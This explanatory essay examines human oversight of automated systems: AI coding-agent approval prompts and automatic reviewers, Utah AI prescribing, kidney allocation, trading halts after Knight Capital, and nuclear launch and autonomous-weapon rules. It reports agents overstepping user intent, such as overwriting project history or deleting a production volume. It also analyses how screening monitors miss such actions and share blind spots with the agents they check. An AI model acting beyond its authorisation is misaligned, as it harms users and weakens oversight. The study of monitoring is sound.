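Too many permission requests also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips them. At OpenAI, a sizeable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program it writes (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

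Both companies responded by letting software review routine requests. In an example from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would previously have interrupted a person. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer method, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Anthropic made its version the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. If the software blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

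In this arrangement every risky action is still held, but usually no person reviews it. In an earlier test, Anthropic's screening software missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of these misses, the software detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic accepted that the switch is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

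Anthropic's experiment compared the software with people who saw every request. It did not test people who see only the few requests the software flags as doubtful. They would probably do better than 13.6%, since they would be less tired and have more reason to expect trouble.

### Which actions should wait

If people can review only a few actions well, someone has to choose which ones. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a method for software security that depends on five properties of an action:

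- Consequence: how much harm it does if it is wrong.
- Reversibility: whether anyone can undo it, and how quickly.
- Time: whether a competent person could review it before it is too late to act.
- Verifiability: whether something independent of the AI can check it.
- Adversarial exposure: whether an attacker could influence the information behind it.

Of the five properties, Ghanem considers reversibility the most important, because the only loss from a reversible mistake is the time and money needed to fix it. The five properties determine the highest level of automation allowed. Level 0 is purely manual work, and the other levels are as follows.

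| Level | Who acts | When it is allowed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The system acts alone | Undoing the action is quick and automatic, the possible harm is small, an independent check exists and attackers have little influence | Removing duplicate security alerts |
| 3 | The system acts within preset limits, while a person can stop it and later audits a sample | There is no time for review, and the action is either reversible or checkable. Also allowed if only one condition for level 4 fails | Blocking a suspicious internet address for a limited time |
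| 2 | The system acts after a person approves | The action is harmful if wrong or hard to undo, and there is time for review | Adding AI-written code that controls logins |
| 1 | The system advises and a person acts | No independent check exists, and either the possible harm or the exposure to attackers is high | Interpreting strange behaviour in an industrial control system |

Under this scheme, deleting the PocketOS volume belonged at level 2 because it was harmful, permanent and not urgent. Railway's 48-hour window makes the same deletion reversible, which weakens the case for asking a person first. Reversibility can therefore replace approval if someone notices the mistake in time. This would not work for an agent that publishes confidential data, because nobody can make the people who read it forget it.

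Ghanem's rule for level 3 is looser than the reasoning behind it. Ghanem says a system should act quickly only when its actions are reversible, and should not be able to take an irreversible action that cannot wait for approval. But the rule also allows urgent actions that can be checked, even if they cannot be reversed. Requiring reversibility seems safer for software that might take a hospital's computers offline.

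Verifiability requires a check that does not make the same mistakes as the AI. Ghanem measures this with a ratio:

ρ = (share of the AI's own errors that the checker misses) / (share of other errors that the checker misses)

If a checker misses 25% of the agent's own dangerous commands but only 10% of dangerous commands from elsewhere, the ratio of the two rates, ρ, is 2.5, and tests with planted commands will make the checker look better than it is. A ratio of 1 means the checker is independent of the agent. Ghanem expects models with similar training to share blind spots, though nobody has yet tested this across building, defending and attacking software together. This matters for Claude Code and Codex because each company uses its own models to screen its own agent. Anthropic's screening missed 11% of the planted commands and 17% of the real ones, a ratio of about 1.5. But the planted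 commands were obviously dangerous and there were only 52 real ones, so the difference may not reflect shared blind spots. A short conventional program that refuses to delete anything on a list of live databases would not share the model's errors.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A pilot in Utah reduces human approval in stages. The state approved it on 5 October 2026, and it lets an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, physicians review the prescriptions after they are issued, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

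Only the first stage, which covers 100 patients, holds prescriptions until a physician has reviewed them. After that, a physician who finds a mistake has to contact a patient who may already be using the medicine. This is tolerable for most acne creams, because a patient who gets a rash can stop using the cream. An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, including some for diabetes and depression, and a mistake with these could do much more harm. Its stages are longer, with physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

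A hundred patients are enough to reveal a system that often goes wrong, but not one that rarely does. If reviewers find no errors among n patients, and they have a catch rate of c, the error rate could still plausibly be as high as

3 / (n × c)

with 95% confidence. For 100 patients and perfect reviewers, that is 3%. If the reviewers catch only half of the errors, it is 6%. Even after 500 patients without a known error, the same reviewers could rule out only error rates above 1.2%. Moving from one stage to the next should therefore depend on what the reviewers found and how good they are at finding it, as well as on how many patients they have seen.

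### Kidneys that are hard to place

Another approach is to let the system decide the clear cases and send the uncertain ones to people. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, tested this on past records of kidneys from deceased American donors. Organisations that place these kidneys offer each one to compatible patients in order of priority. Kidneys deteriorate while these offers are made, and nearly 30% of those recovered in 2023 were never transplanted. An organisation can depart from this order and offer a kidney to someone more likely to accept it, but this passes over patients with higher priority.

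The system estimates p, the probability that a patient will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. Keeping to the order when nobody accepts counts as a cost of 1, and leaving it unnecessarily as a cost of β. The expected costs are then 1 − p for keeping to the order and β × p for leaving it, so the system should keep to the order if

p ≥ 1 / (1 + β)

The researchers set β at 0.5, which puts the threshold at two-thirds.

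Since p is only an estimate, the system also calculates a range that should contain the true value. If the range runs from 3% to 7%, the kidney should clearly leave the normal order. If it runs from 49% to 71%, it includes the threshold, and the system abstains. Two models do this separately. When both abstain or they contradict each other, the system defers the decision. When only one abstains, the system follows the other.

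Of 21,574 kidneys in the test, the system decided 93.5% and deferred 6.5% to people. Its two models agreed on 17,121 kidneys and were right on 85% of those. For another 3,060, only one model gave an answer, which was right about 58% of the time. The system should probably have deferred those too. That would have raised the deferred share to 21% and removed a third of the mistakes among the cases it decided, but people would have had three times as many kidneys to consider while the organs deteriorated.

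The test deferred cases to a more complex model, which was right about 70% of the time, instead of to people, so it did not show whether people would have decided those cases better. The records also cover only whether patients accepted a kidney, not how well they did after a transplant.

People could do more of their checking in advance. The system decides using 113 readable rules, so doctors could approve or reject each rule before anyone used it, instead of reviewing thousands of kidneys one by one. In a trial of this idea, an AI agent compared the rules with medical research. It would have kept 62, sent 43 to physicians and considered reversing 8. Most of the eight concerned kidneys with acute injury, which recent studies suggest can still do well. By correcting such a rule, a doctor would fix every later decision based on it.

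### Who set the thresholds

Someone had to choose the numbers that each of these systems depends on. In Utah, the legislature authorised the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to relax rules for companies testing AI. The resulting contract, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), is between that office, the division that licenses professionals, and Nolla's companies. It lasts twelve months and incorporates the company's final proposal and safety protocol. The state negotiated and approved the terms, but they were first proposed by the business they restrict. Patients were not a party to the contract, but they can decline to use the service, and the contract generally preserves their right to seek legal remedies if the service physically harms them.

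Patients waiting for a kidney would have no such choice. A kidney with a 60% chance of acceptance leaves the normal order at β = 0.5 but stays in it at β = 1, where the threshold is 50%. The weight given to fairness against saving more organs can therefore determine whether someone near the top of the list is passed over, and setting that weight is not a medical question. The researchers chose 0.5 for their study and left how to determine people's preferences to later work. They suggest this work could draw on studies of clinicians and placement staff, but the patients on the list have at least as good a claim to be asked.

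Developers set the thresholds for coding agents, and customers can change many of them. Ghanem would leave the choice to an "accountable owner", a named person in the organisation who answers for the results. This makes it clear whom to blame, but it gives outsiders no say. The car rental companies and their customers did not help decide what an agent at PocketOS could delete, and most of them could not have known that such deletions were possible.

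*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes consulting more widely about who should receive humanitarian aid first. Its system would learn how to weigh people's needs from a survey in six languages, though it has not yet used any real answers. It could put people in a queue for human review but never reject anyone by itself. This would prevent automatic refusals, but when money is short, the order of the queue matters almost as much, because the money could run out before a person reviews the households that the software ranks last.

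## Trading halts and kill switches in financial markets

Stock trading software sends thousands of orders a second, too many for people to approve one at a time, so brokers and exchanges rely on automatic limits and halts. In 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, partly because it had limits that were not connected to anything that could stop its software.

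### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, later investigated the failure and reached a settlement with Knight. The settlement, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the failure to Power Peg, a function the firm had stopped using in 2003. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

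Power Peg had used a counter to detect when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not check whether Power Peg still worked. In 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the signal that had once switched it on. Any server that still had the old code would therefore start Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

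- From 27 July: a technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked the work.
- 1 August, 8:01 a.m.: an internal system began sending staff e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
- 9:30 a.m.: the market opened. Seven servers worked properly, but the eighth kept sending orders however many shares Knight had already traded. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held trades Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order.
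- The next three-quarters of an hour: technicians looked for the fault while SMARS went on trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which started Power Peg on those as well.
- About 10:15 a.m.: Knight stopped the orders. By then 212 customer orders had produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

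The losses brought Knight close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

The account Knight's senior staff were watching had a $2 million limit, but nothing happened when the position passed it. Their monitoring screen did not display the limits, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. If the unwanted positions grew at a constant rate, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so a limit connected to SMARS, Knight's order router, would have stopped the router almost immediately. Knight already had such an automatic stop for some of one trading group's strategies.

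The technicians could have disconnected SMARS first and looked for the cause afterwards, which would have delayed some customers' orders. But Knight had given them no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The SEC also thought a second technician could have prevented the episode by checking the installation. People can review new software before it goes live, since this happens rarely and takes little time, even though they cannot review millions of orders.

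### Stopping one firm's orders

US Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010, already required Knight to have better controls. A broker's systems must reject an order before it reaches the market if it would take the broker or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also catch orders whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. The broker sets the limits, reviews the controls at least once a year, and has its chief executive certify that the controls comply with the rule.

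Knight's chief executive signed the certificate in March 2012. It stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, a drafting error he did not notice. Staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they functioned, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when another part of the firm accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million, but it fixed only that particular fault.

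Knight's case suggests that self-interest may not produce good safeguards. Knight bore most of the losses from its own mistake and still had no effective way to stop its trading, whereas a benefits agency that skips a check passes most of the harm to claimants.

European law also requires a kill switch. Under Article 12 of the EU's rules on algorithmic trading, in the chapter *Resilience of trading systems*, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client responsible for each order. ESMA (2017), the EU's securities regulator, considers this essential when an algorithm does not behave as expected.

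Knight had to cut its SMARS program off from the market as well as cancel its orders. Millions of orders had already become trades, and SMARS would have replaced any cancelled orders with new ones. A firm whose own systems have failed may be unable even to cancel its orders. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), which the British regulator FCA reproduces in its handbook, therefore requires exchanges to be able to cancel a member's orders at the member's request. Exchanges must also be able to cancel orders without a request when they find erroneous duplicates, or after they or a regulator have suspended trading.

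### Price bands and market-wide halts

A firm's own limits cannot stop a fall that many firms cause together. American exchanges use price bands for single stocks under a scheme called Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD). For most large companies, the bands lie 5% above and below the average price of the previous five minutes, and are wider just before the close. Nobody may trade outside them. If the price stays at a band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. The *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, by the committee of exchanges that runs the scheme, found no need to adjust the bands.

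Exchanges stop trading in all stocks when the whole market falls far enough. The NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) gives three thresholds, each measured against the previous day's close of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

| Level | Fall in the index | Length of the halt | When it can happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | At least 15 minutes | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m. |
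| 2 | 13% | At least 15 minutes | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m. |
| 3 | 20% | Rest of the day | Any time |

The S&P 500 closed at 7,353.73 on 5 November 2026, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *米国株が急落、S&P500は4.36％安* (2026). This set the next day's thresholds at about 6,839, 6,398 and 5,883. If the index had fallen to 6,839 at 10 a.m., the exchanges would have stopped trading until at least 10:15 and then reopened each stock with an auction. If it had then recovered to 7,000 and dropped to 6,839 again at noon, trading would have continued, because each level applies only once a day. A fall to 6,398 at 2 p.m. would have caused a second halt, but the same fall at 3:30 would not have. A fall to 5,883 would have ended trading for the day.

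The index had lost 4.36% on 5 November, its largest fall since April 2025, without reaching any threshold. South Korea's market followed the next morning, dropping more than 8% within three minutes of opening, and the exchange stopped trading for 20 minutes. This was its tenth such halt of the year, according to The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

Thresholds can become outdated if nobody revises them. The first American rules, from 1988, stopped trading when the Dow Jones index lost 250 points, which was then a fall of 12%. Share prices rose so much that by 1996 a 250-point fall was only 4.5%. The SEC raised the number to 350, but in October 1997 trading stopped after a fall of about 4.5%, which the industry thought too small to justify a halt. The exchanges then switched to percentages, starting at 10%. That was too high to stop trading during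 the "flash crash" of May 2010, when prices fell 9% and quickly rebounded, so in 2012 the SEC approved the present levels.

South Korea may have a similar problem with its "sidecar", a five-minute stop that applies only to program trading, in which computers buy and sell many stocks at once. It begins when a futures contract on the main index moves 5% and stays there for a minute. *Do Korea's sidecars still work?* (Im, 2026) counted 49 sidecars on the main market by September, compared with 26 in 2008, during the financial crisis. The rules date from 2001, and market experts told Im they were outdated. The trigger also responds the same way to a real disruption and a brief imbalance caused by one large trade. The United States abolished its own sidecars in 1999.

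### Whether halts calm a market

China had the worst experience with market-wide halts. After a series of crashes in 2015, its exchanges introduced them on 4 January 2016. A 5% move in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended it for the day. The market fell through both thresholds on the first day and again on 7 January, when trading ended within about half an hour of the opening. Shares lost more than 10% in four trading days, and the authorities suspended the rule.

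Critics think the halts made the fall worse. An investor who expects trading to stop has a reason to sell before it does, and these sales bring the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. China's thresholds probably made it unusually strong, because after the first halt a further fall of only two percentage points would stop trading until the next day. In the United States, the first two thresholds are six points apart, and the second halt lasts only 15 minutes.

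An advisory committee cited the Chinese evidence in 2016 when it suggested that the SEC raise the first American threshold from 7% to 10%. The SEC left it at 7%, and in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the index reached that level four times in ten days. After each halt it fell further:

| Date | Lowest point of the day, against the previous close |
|---|---|
| 9 March | −8.01% |
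| 12 March | −9.58% |
| 16 March | −12.18% |
| 18 March | −9.83% |

Defenders of halts reply that the purpose is to give investors time to think, and that prices should keep falling if the news is bad enough. A working group of exchanges and industry advisers tested whether trading became calmer by measuring how much quoted prices changed from second to second. It compared the four days with halts to January 2020 and to the other turbulent days between late February and 1 May. After the halts, the swings shrank or stabilised at about the level of those other turbulent days. The group also saw no magnet effect. On 11 March, for example, the index fell 6.07% but did not reach 7%.

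The SEC concluded in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), the order that made the halt rules permanent, that the halts did not appear to have harmed the market but that the evidence of a calming effect was inconclusive. Price swings are normally largest just after the opening and then shrink even without a halt. Three of the four halts came at or near the opening, so there was hardly any earlier trading to compare with. This timing also weakens the evidence about the magnet effect. On 16 March the halt began one second after the market opened, which left nobody time to rush to sell.

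Researchers at WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, examined individual trades and quotes around the same halts. They found that selling pressure eased after trading resumed, and that traders held back from aggressive orders just before the halts, the opposite of what the magnet effect predicts. WFE's members operate these halts, so it has an interest in the result. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a difference-in-differences method, comparing the change after a halt with the change in a group that had none. It found that price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices grew immediately after the reopening, but trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the stocks that had suffered most. The two studies are compatible, since prices can be volatile for a few minutes after a halt while buyers return.

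A short halt can be justified without strong evidence, because waiting 15 minutes does most investors very little harm. Closing for the day does much more harm and also creates the strongest incentive to sell early. The American market has never reached the 20% threshold, so there are no data on what sellers would do as the market approached it, but China's experience is a reason to worry that they would sell early.

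### Cancelling trades afterwards

Exchanges can also undo some trades. *SEC approves exchange rules to prevent 'clearly erroneous' trades* explains that under American rules a trade is "clearly erroneous" if its price was too far from the market price at the time. A firm that has typed an extra zero must quickly ask for a review. The exchange compares the trade's price with a reference price, usually that of the last trade before the mistake, and cancels the trade if the difference exceeds a published percentage.

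The exchanges cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks, whose prices had moved by at least 30%, and this was not enough to rescue the firm. The other trades stood, even though they were plainly mistakes too. Exchanges judge by price rather than by whether a trade was a mistake because the person on the other side has usually done nothing wrong and may already have sold the shares to someone else. Unlike restoring a deleted database, cancelling a trade takes a bargain away from a stranger. Firms would also have less reason to prevent mistakes if they could undo them all.

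Cancellation works better for repairing a halt that was slightly late, because exchanges only have to check when the trades took place, not judge whether the prices were reasonable. In March 2020 some options exchanges reacted slowly, and about 5,000 trades went through after the halts had begun. The exchanges cancelled all of them.

Exchanges are now extending both protections to overnight trading. The SEC's April notice, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026), allows Nasdaq to trade 23 hours a day on weekdays and to apply its rules on erroneous trades during the night session. In August the SEC approved price bands for single stocks between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. According to PolicyRisk's *Exchanges Add Safety Bands for After-Hours Stock Swings* (2026), the exchanges will at first reject orders more than 20% away from a reference price, and plan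 to replace this with a revised system in 2027. The exchanges told the SEC in a letter that they expect the new overnight hours to start on 6 December 2026. The 7% and 13% halts will not operate at night, when fewer people are trading and a single faulty program could move prices further.

### Who chose the thresholds

No official chooses when a market-wide trading halt starts or ends, whereas the Australian official who paused benefit cancellations chose both. Everyone knows the thresholds and the length of each halt beforehand. A bank that is losing money cannot lobby for a halt, and a politician cannot delay one until after an election, as might happen with an order to shut down an AI model.

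The procedure for setting the thresholds is also good in principle. An exchange proposes a rule, the SEC publishes it for comment, and the rule becomes permanent only if the SEC approves it. But nobody commented on the proposal to make the market-wide halts permanent, and the SEC (2026) received no comments on the overnight bands either. The working group that studied the 2020 halts consisted of exchanges and their industry advisers. Millions of people have pensions that depend on these rules, and they probably did not know they had a right to object.

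In 2021 the SEC provided some of the scrutiny that the public had not. It questioned the New York Stock Exchange's proposal because it included no continuing assessment of whether the halts still suited the market. The exchange then agreed to join other exchanges in reporting to the SEC within six months of any halt and reviewing the rules after any fall of more than 5%. It also agreed to take part in the industry-wide tests. Some of its members must join at least one test a year, and NYSE Regulation's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026) invited others to join the one on 11 April. The exchanges still write the reports on their own halts, but the SEC reads them and can demand changes.

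The index is a less obvious weakness, because an error in it could halt the whole market needlessly or leave it running when it should be halted. A private company, S&P Dow Jones Indices, calculates the index at three separate sites, but in 2022 it had no completely independent backup. The company told the exchanges that it intended to have a separate organisation calculate the index as well.

American law also lets the SEC suspend all trading at its discretion for up to 90 days, unless the President objects. Some emergencies do not show up in prices until it is too late for a threshold to help. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the New York exchanges stayed closed for four trading days, although no index had fallen far enough to close them.

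## Human authorisation of nuclear launch and autonomous weapons

Stock exchange computers halt trading automatically when an index falls far enough, whereas people order and check a US nuclear launch. The president alone decides to launch, and others then check that the order is genuine before any weapon leaves its base. Nobody has the authority to hold the order back because it seems unwise. US rules for autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets on their own, place most checks before the armed forces receive the weapon, so a strike may go ahead without anyone approving it individually.

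### From the president's decision to the launch

The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024) describes the first two steps of a launch, and former launch officers have described the others:

1. Decision. The president would normally confer with military leaders if sensors detected an attack. An aide carries a case, known as the "football", with prepared war plans. The president can choose one without anyone's agreement.
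2. Authentication. The president reads out a code from a personal card, so that officers at the Pentagon know who is giving the order.
3. Two-person rule. The order goes to the crews in code, and two officers compare it with codes from a locked safe. To launch a land-based missile, both must then turn their keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach.
4. Coded locks. The weapons stay locked until the crew enters a code, which arrives with the order.

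The president's card prevents an impostor from ordering a launch, the two-person rule stops a single officer from starting a war, and the locks make a weapon hard to use without an order. But these safeguards would not stop an order that the president gave because of a false warning, since the codes would still match. The two launch officers decide only whether the message is authentic, whereas the two people who check a face match under the EU's AI Act have to decide whether the software is right.

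A crew's refusal might not stop a launch, because five crews share control of a squadron of 50 land-based missiles and two of them are enough to fire all 50. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to serve on a missile crew, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

Military officers are required to obey only legal orders, so they could object that a strike would break the laws of war, for example by killing civilians out of proportion to its military purpose. The Congressional Research Service expects such an objection to lead to consultation and a changed order rather than a refusal. Consultation could delay a launch, but only if the president was willing to discuss the objection.

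The most senior officer in the armed forces has no veto either. In January 2021, according to the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the officers who would handle a launch order to make sure he was involved. Milley later wrote to Congress that he belonged to the "chain of communication" but not to the chain of command. He could help confirm an order and make sure the president understood the consequences. If he had blocked a valid order, he might have prevented a catastrophe, but he would have taken a power that voters had given to the president.

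### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov could not launch anything himself. His job was to tell his superiors what the system had detected, and he told them that it was a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

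Petrov reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and had faults, and the radar operators saw nothing. The computer did not take the first two points into account, although they greatly affect how likely an alarm is to be real. If the chance of a real attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000, and the satellites produced a false alarm on one night in 1,000, an alarm would mean a real attack only about 1% of the time. If only one real attack in twenty would begin with so few missiles, while most false alarms showed only a few, the chance would fall to about 1 in 2,000.

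Petrov was much less certain than that, and later put the odds at about even. He had trained as an engineer, and he thought that his colleagues, who were career soldiers, would have reported an attack. No rule required the duty officer to ask whether the warning made sense, so the Soviet Union was lucky in who was working that night. A report from another officer would not necessarily have caused a war, because the generals and the political leadership would still have had to decide, and the radars would still have shown nothing. Petrov kept a false warning from people who would have had only minutes to consider it, and nobody knows what they would have done.

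Petrov's main argument would not have helped the Americans four years earlier. In November 1979 someone loaded a training exercise into the live computers of NORAD, the North American air defence command, and the screens showed the full-scale Soviet attack that everyone expected in a real war. Officers found the mistake within minutes by checking the satellites and radars directly. This check was a more dependable safeguard than Petrov's intuition, because any trained officer could have made it.

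### Requiring the consent of Congress

American presidents have held sole power to order a nuclear launch since the early years of nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces the first written form of this power to a 1948 National Security Council paper and attributes it largely to tradition. The Congressional Research Service considers it inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief. The disagreement affects whether Congress could limit the power by passing a law, since a law can override a tradition but not the Constitution.

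Several bills would limit the president's power to order a nuclear strike. The Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, reintroduced in 2023, would bar the president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. A weaker bill would require the defence secretary to notify Congress before carrying out certain launch orders. In 2018, the political scientist Richard Betts and the law professor Matthew Waxman proposed that the defence secretary should certify that an order for first use is valid and the attorney general should certify that it is legal.

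The main objection is speed. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that detecting the missile and transmitting the order would leave the president less than ten minutes to decide. Congress could not meet in that time, and hardly anyone proposes that it should. The bills on first use would not restrict retaliation.

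Opponents of the bills also argue that a public debate would warn the enemy, and that allies who rely on American protection might doubt they would get it. The hardest case for the reformers is a president who believes an enemy is about to launch. Striking first would legally count as first use, even though the president might have no more time to decide than during an attack.

Speed may be less valuable than these arguments suggest, even for retaliation. Bombers can leave their bases early, and missiles on submarines might survive an attack, so a president who waits would not necessarily lose the ability to strike back. The United States could lose many of its land-based missiles and perhaps part of its command system during the delay. That would be a very large loss, but a war that began with a false alarm would be worse. Defenders of prompt launch reply that a president who has the option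 need not use it, and that nobody today is likely to mistake an ambiguous warning for an all-out Russian attack.

A law requiring Congress to vote before first use would also give officers something they could easily check, although they still could not verify that an order was wise. It is uncertain whether such a law would be constitutional. Mulligan's *Can Congress Limit President's Power To Launch Nuclear Weapons?* quotes William Rehnquist, later chief justice, who called the scope of congressional war powers "the most difficult area of all" in the Constitution. A president who thought the law invalid might order a strike anyway, and the officers would have to decide within minutes whether the law was valid.

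### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The January 2023 text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), distinguishes three kinds of weapon:

| Kind of weapon | Who selects the target | What a person can do once it is active |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Depends on the weapon. Some homing missiles need no further control after launch |
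| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur" |
| Other autonomous | The weapon | Possibly nothing |

With all three kinds, the people who command or operate the weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. A commander may exercise this judgement without approving each strike, for example by deciding to send a weapon into a particular area for an hour to attack any enemy radar it finds there. The weapon must keep to the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or request further instructions.

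The Arms Control Association pointed out that the 2023 revision again left "appropriate levels" undefined. According to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, the phrase has been central to the American position at the United Nations. Its vagueness has a practical purpose, since a gun that shoots down missiles needs a different amount of control from a drone that hunts people. But the vagueness also makes it hard for anyone outside the Pentagon to show that a weapon breaks the rule.

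The directive requires prior approval for most new autonomous weapons, but not for each strike. Three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the armed forces receive it. They verify, among other things, that the weapon has passed realistic tests, that lawyers have reviewed it and that trained operators can switch it off. A weapon whose software or intended targets have changed substantially must go through the review again. The deputy defence secretary can waive the whole procedure in cases of "urgent military need".

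Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. Supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt if they target objects such as missiles and not people.

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a hurried revision might shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Regular reviews are sensible when the technology changes this quickly, but they also give each administration a yearly chance to loosen the rules.

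### Approving a strike and stopping one

If the operator does not respond, a weapon that needs approval for each target will not fire, but a supervised weapon, in which the operator can only intervene, will. The difference is greatest when an enemy jams the radio link, because a weapon that needs approval becomes useless while a supervised weapon may carry on without supervision. Armies that expect jamming therefore have a strong military reason to prefer weapons that do not need approval.

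An operator can stop a mistaken attack only if they can notice it, judge it and press the button before the weapon hits. A typical anti-ship missile flies at about 300 metres a second. If a ship's automatic gun opens fire when the missile is two kilometres away, the crew has less than seven seconds before impact. In practice they decide earlier, when they switch the gun to automatic. A drone that circles for several minutes before it attacks gives its operator a real chance to intervene.

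The rate of attacks also limits how many mistakes an operator can catch. If a system attacks twelve targets a minute and an operator needs 15 seconds to judge each one, the operator can examine only four of the twelve. An operator who recognises 60% of the mistakes among those four would catch 20% of the system's mistakes overall.

The directive's exemption for defensive systems therefore depends on human supervision when people have the least time for it. The exemption can still be justified, because hesitating may kill everyone on the ship, while a mistake usually destroys only an object. But a mistake can also kill people, as it did in March 2003, when an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both men on board. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.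 British investigators found that the crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms.

Approval of each target can also become a formality when there is no emergency. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, based on interviews with six intelligence officers, that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza for bombing. Some officers spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

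Under the American directive, a bomb that hits a target from a software-generated list would be semi-autonomous because a person chose the target, so it would not need the senior review. Software that only produces the list is not a weapon, so the directive would not cover it. The House of Representatives' defence committee wants to close this gap. Its draft of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

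### International commitments

The United States, Britain and France declared in 2022 that people would control every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement. These are political promises without inspections, and a nuclear power is unlikely to let a rival examine its command system.

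A Senate committee went further in June 2026. Its draft defence bill would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The draft would not prohibit AI in nuclear targeting, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. A ban on launch decisions alone would not prevent what happened in 1983, when people controlled launch decisions but a machine supplied the warning. The three countries' promise of 2022 is better on this point because it covers the information that leaders receive.

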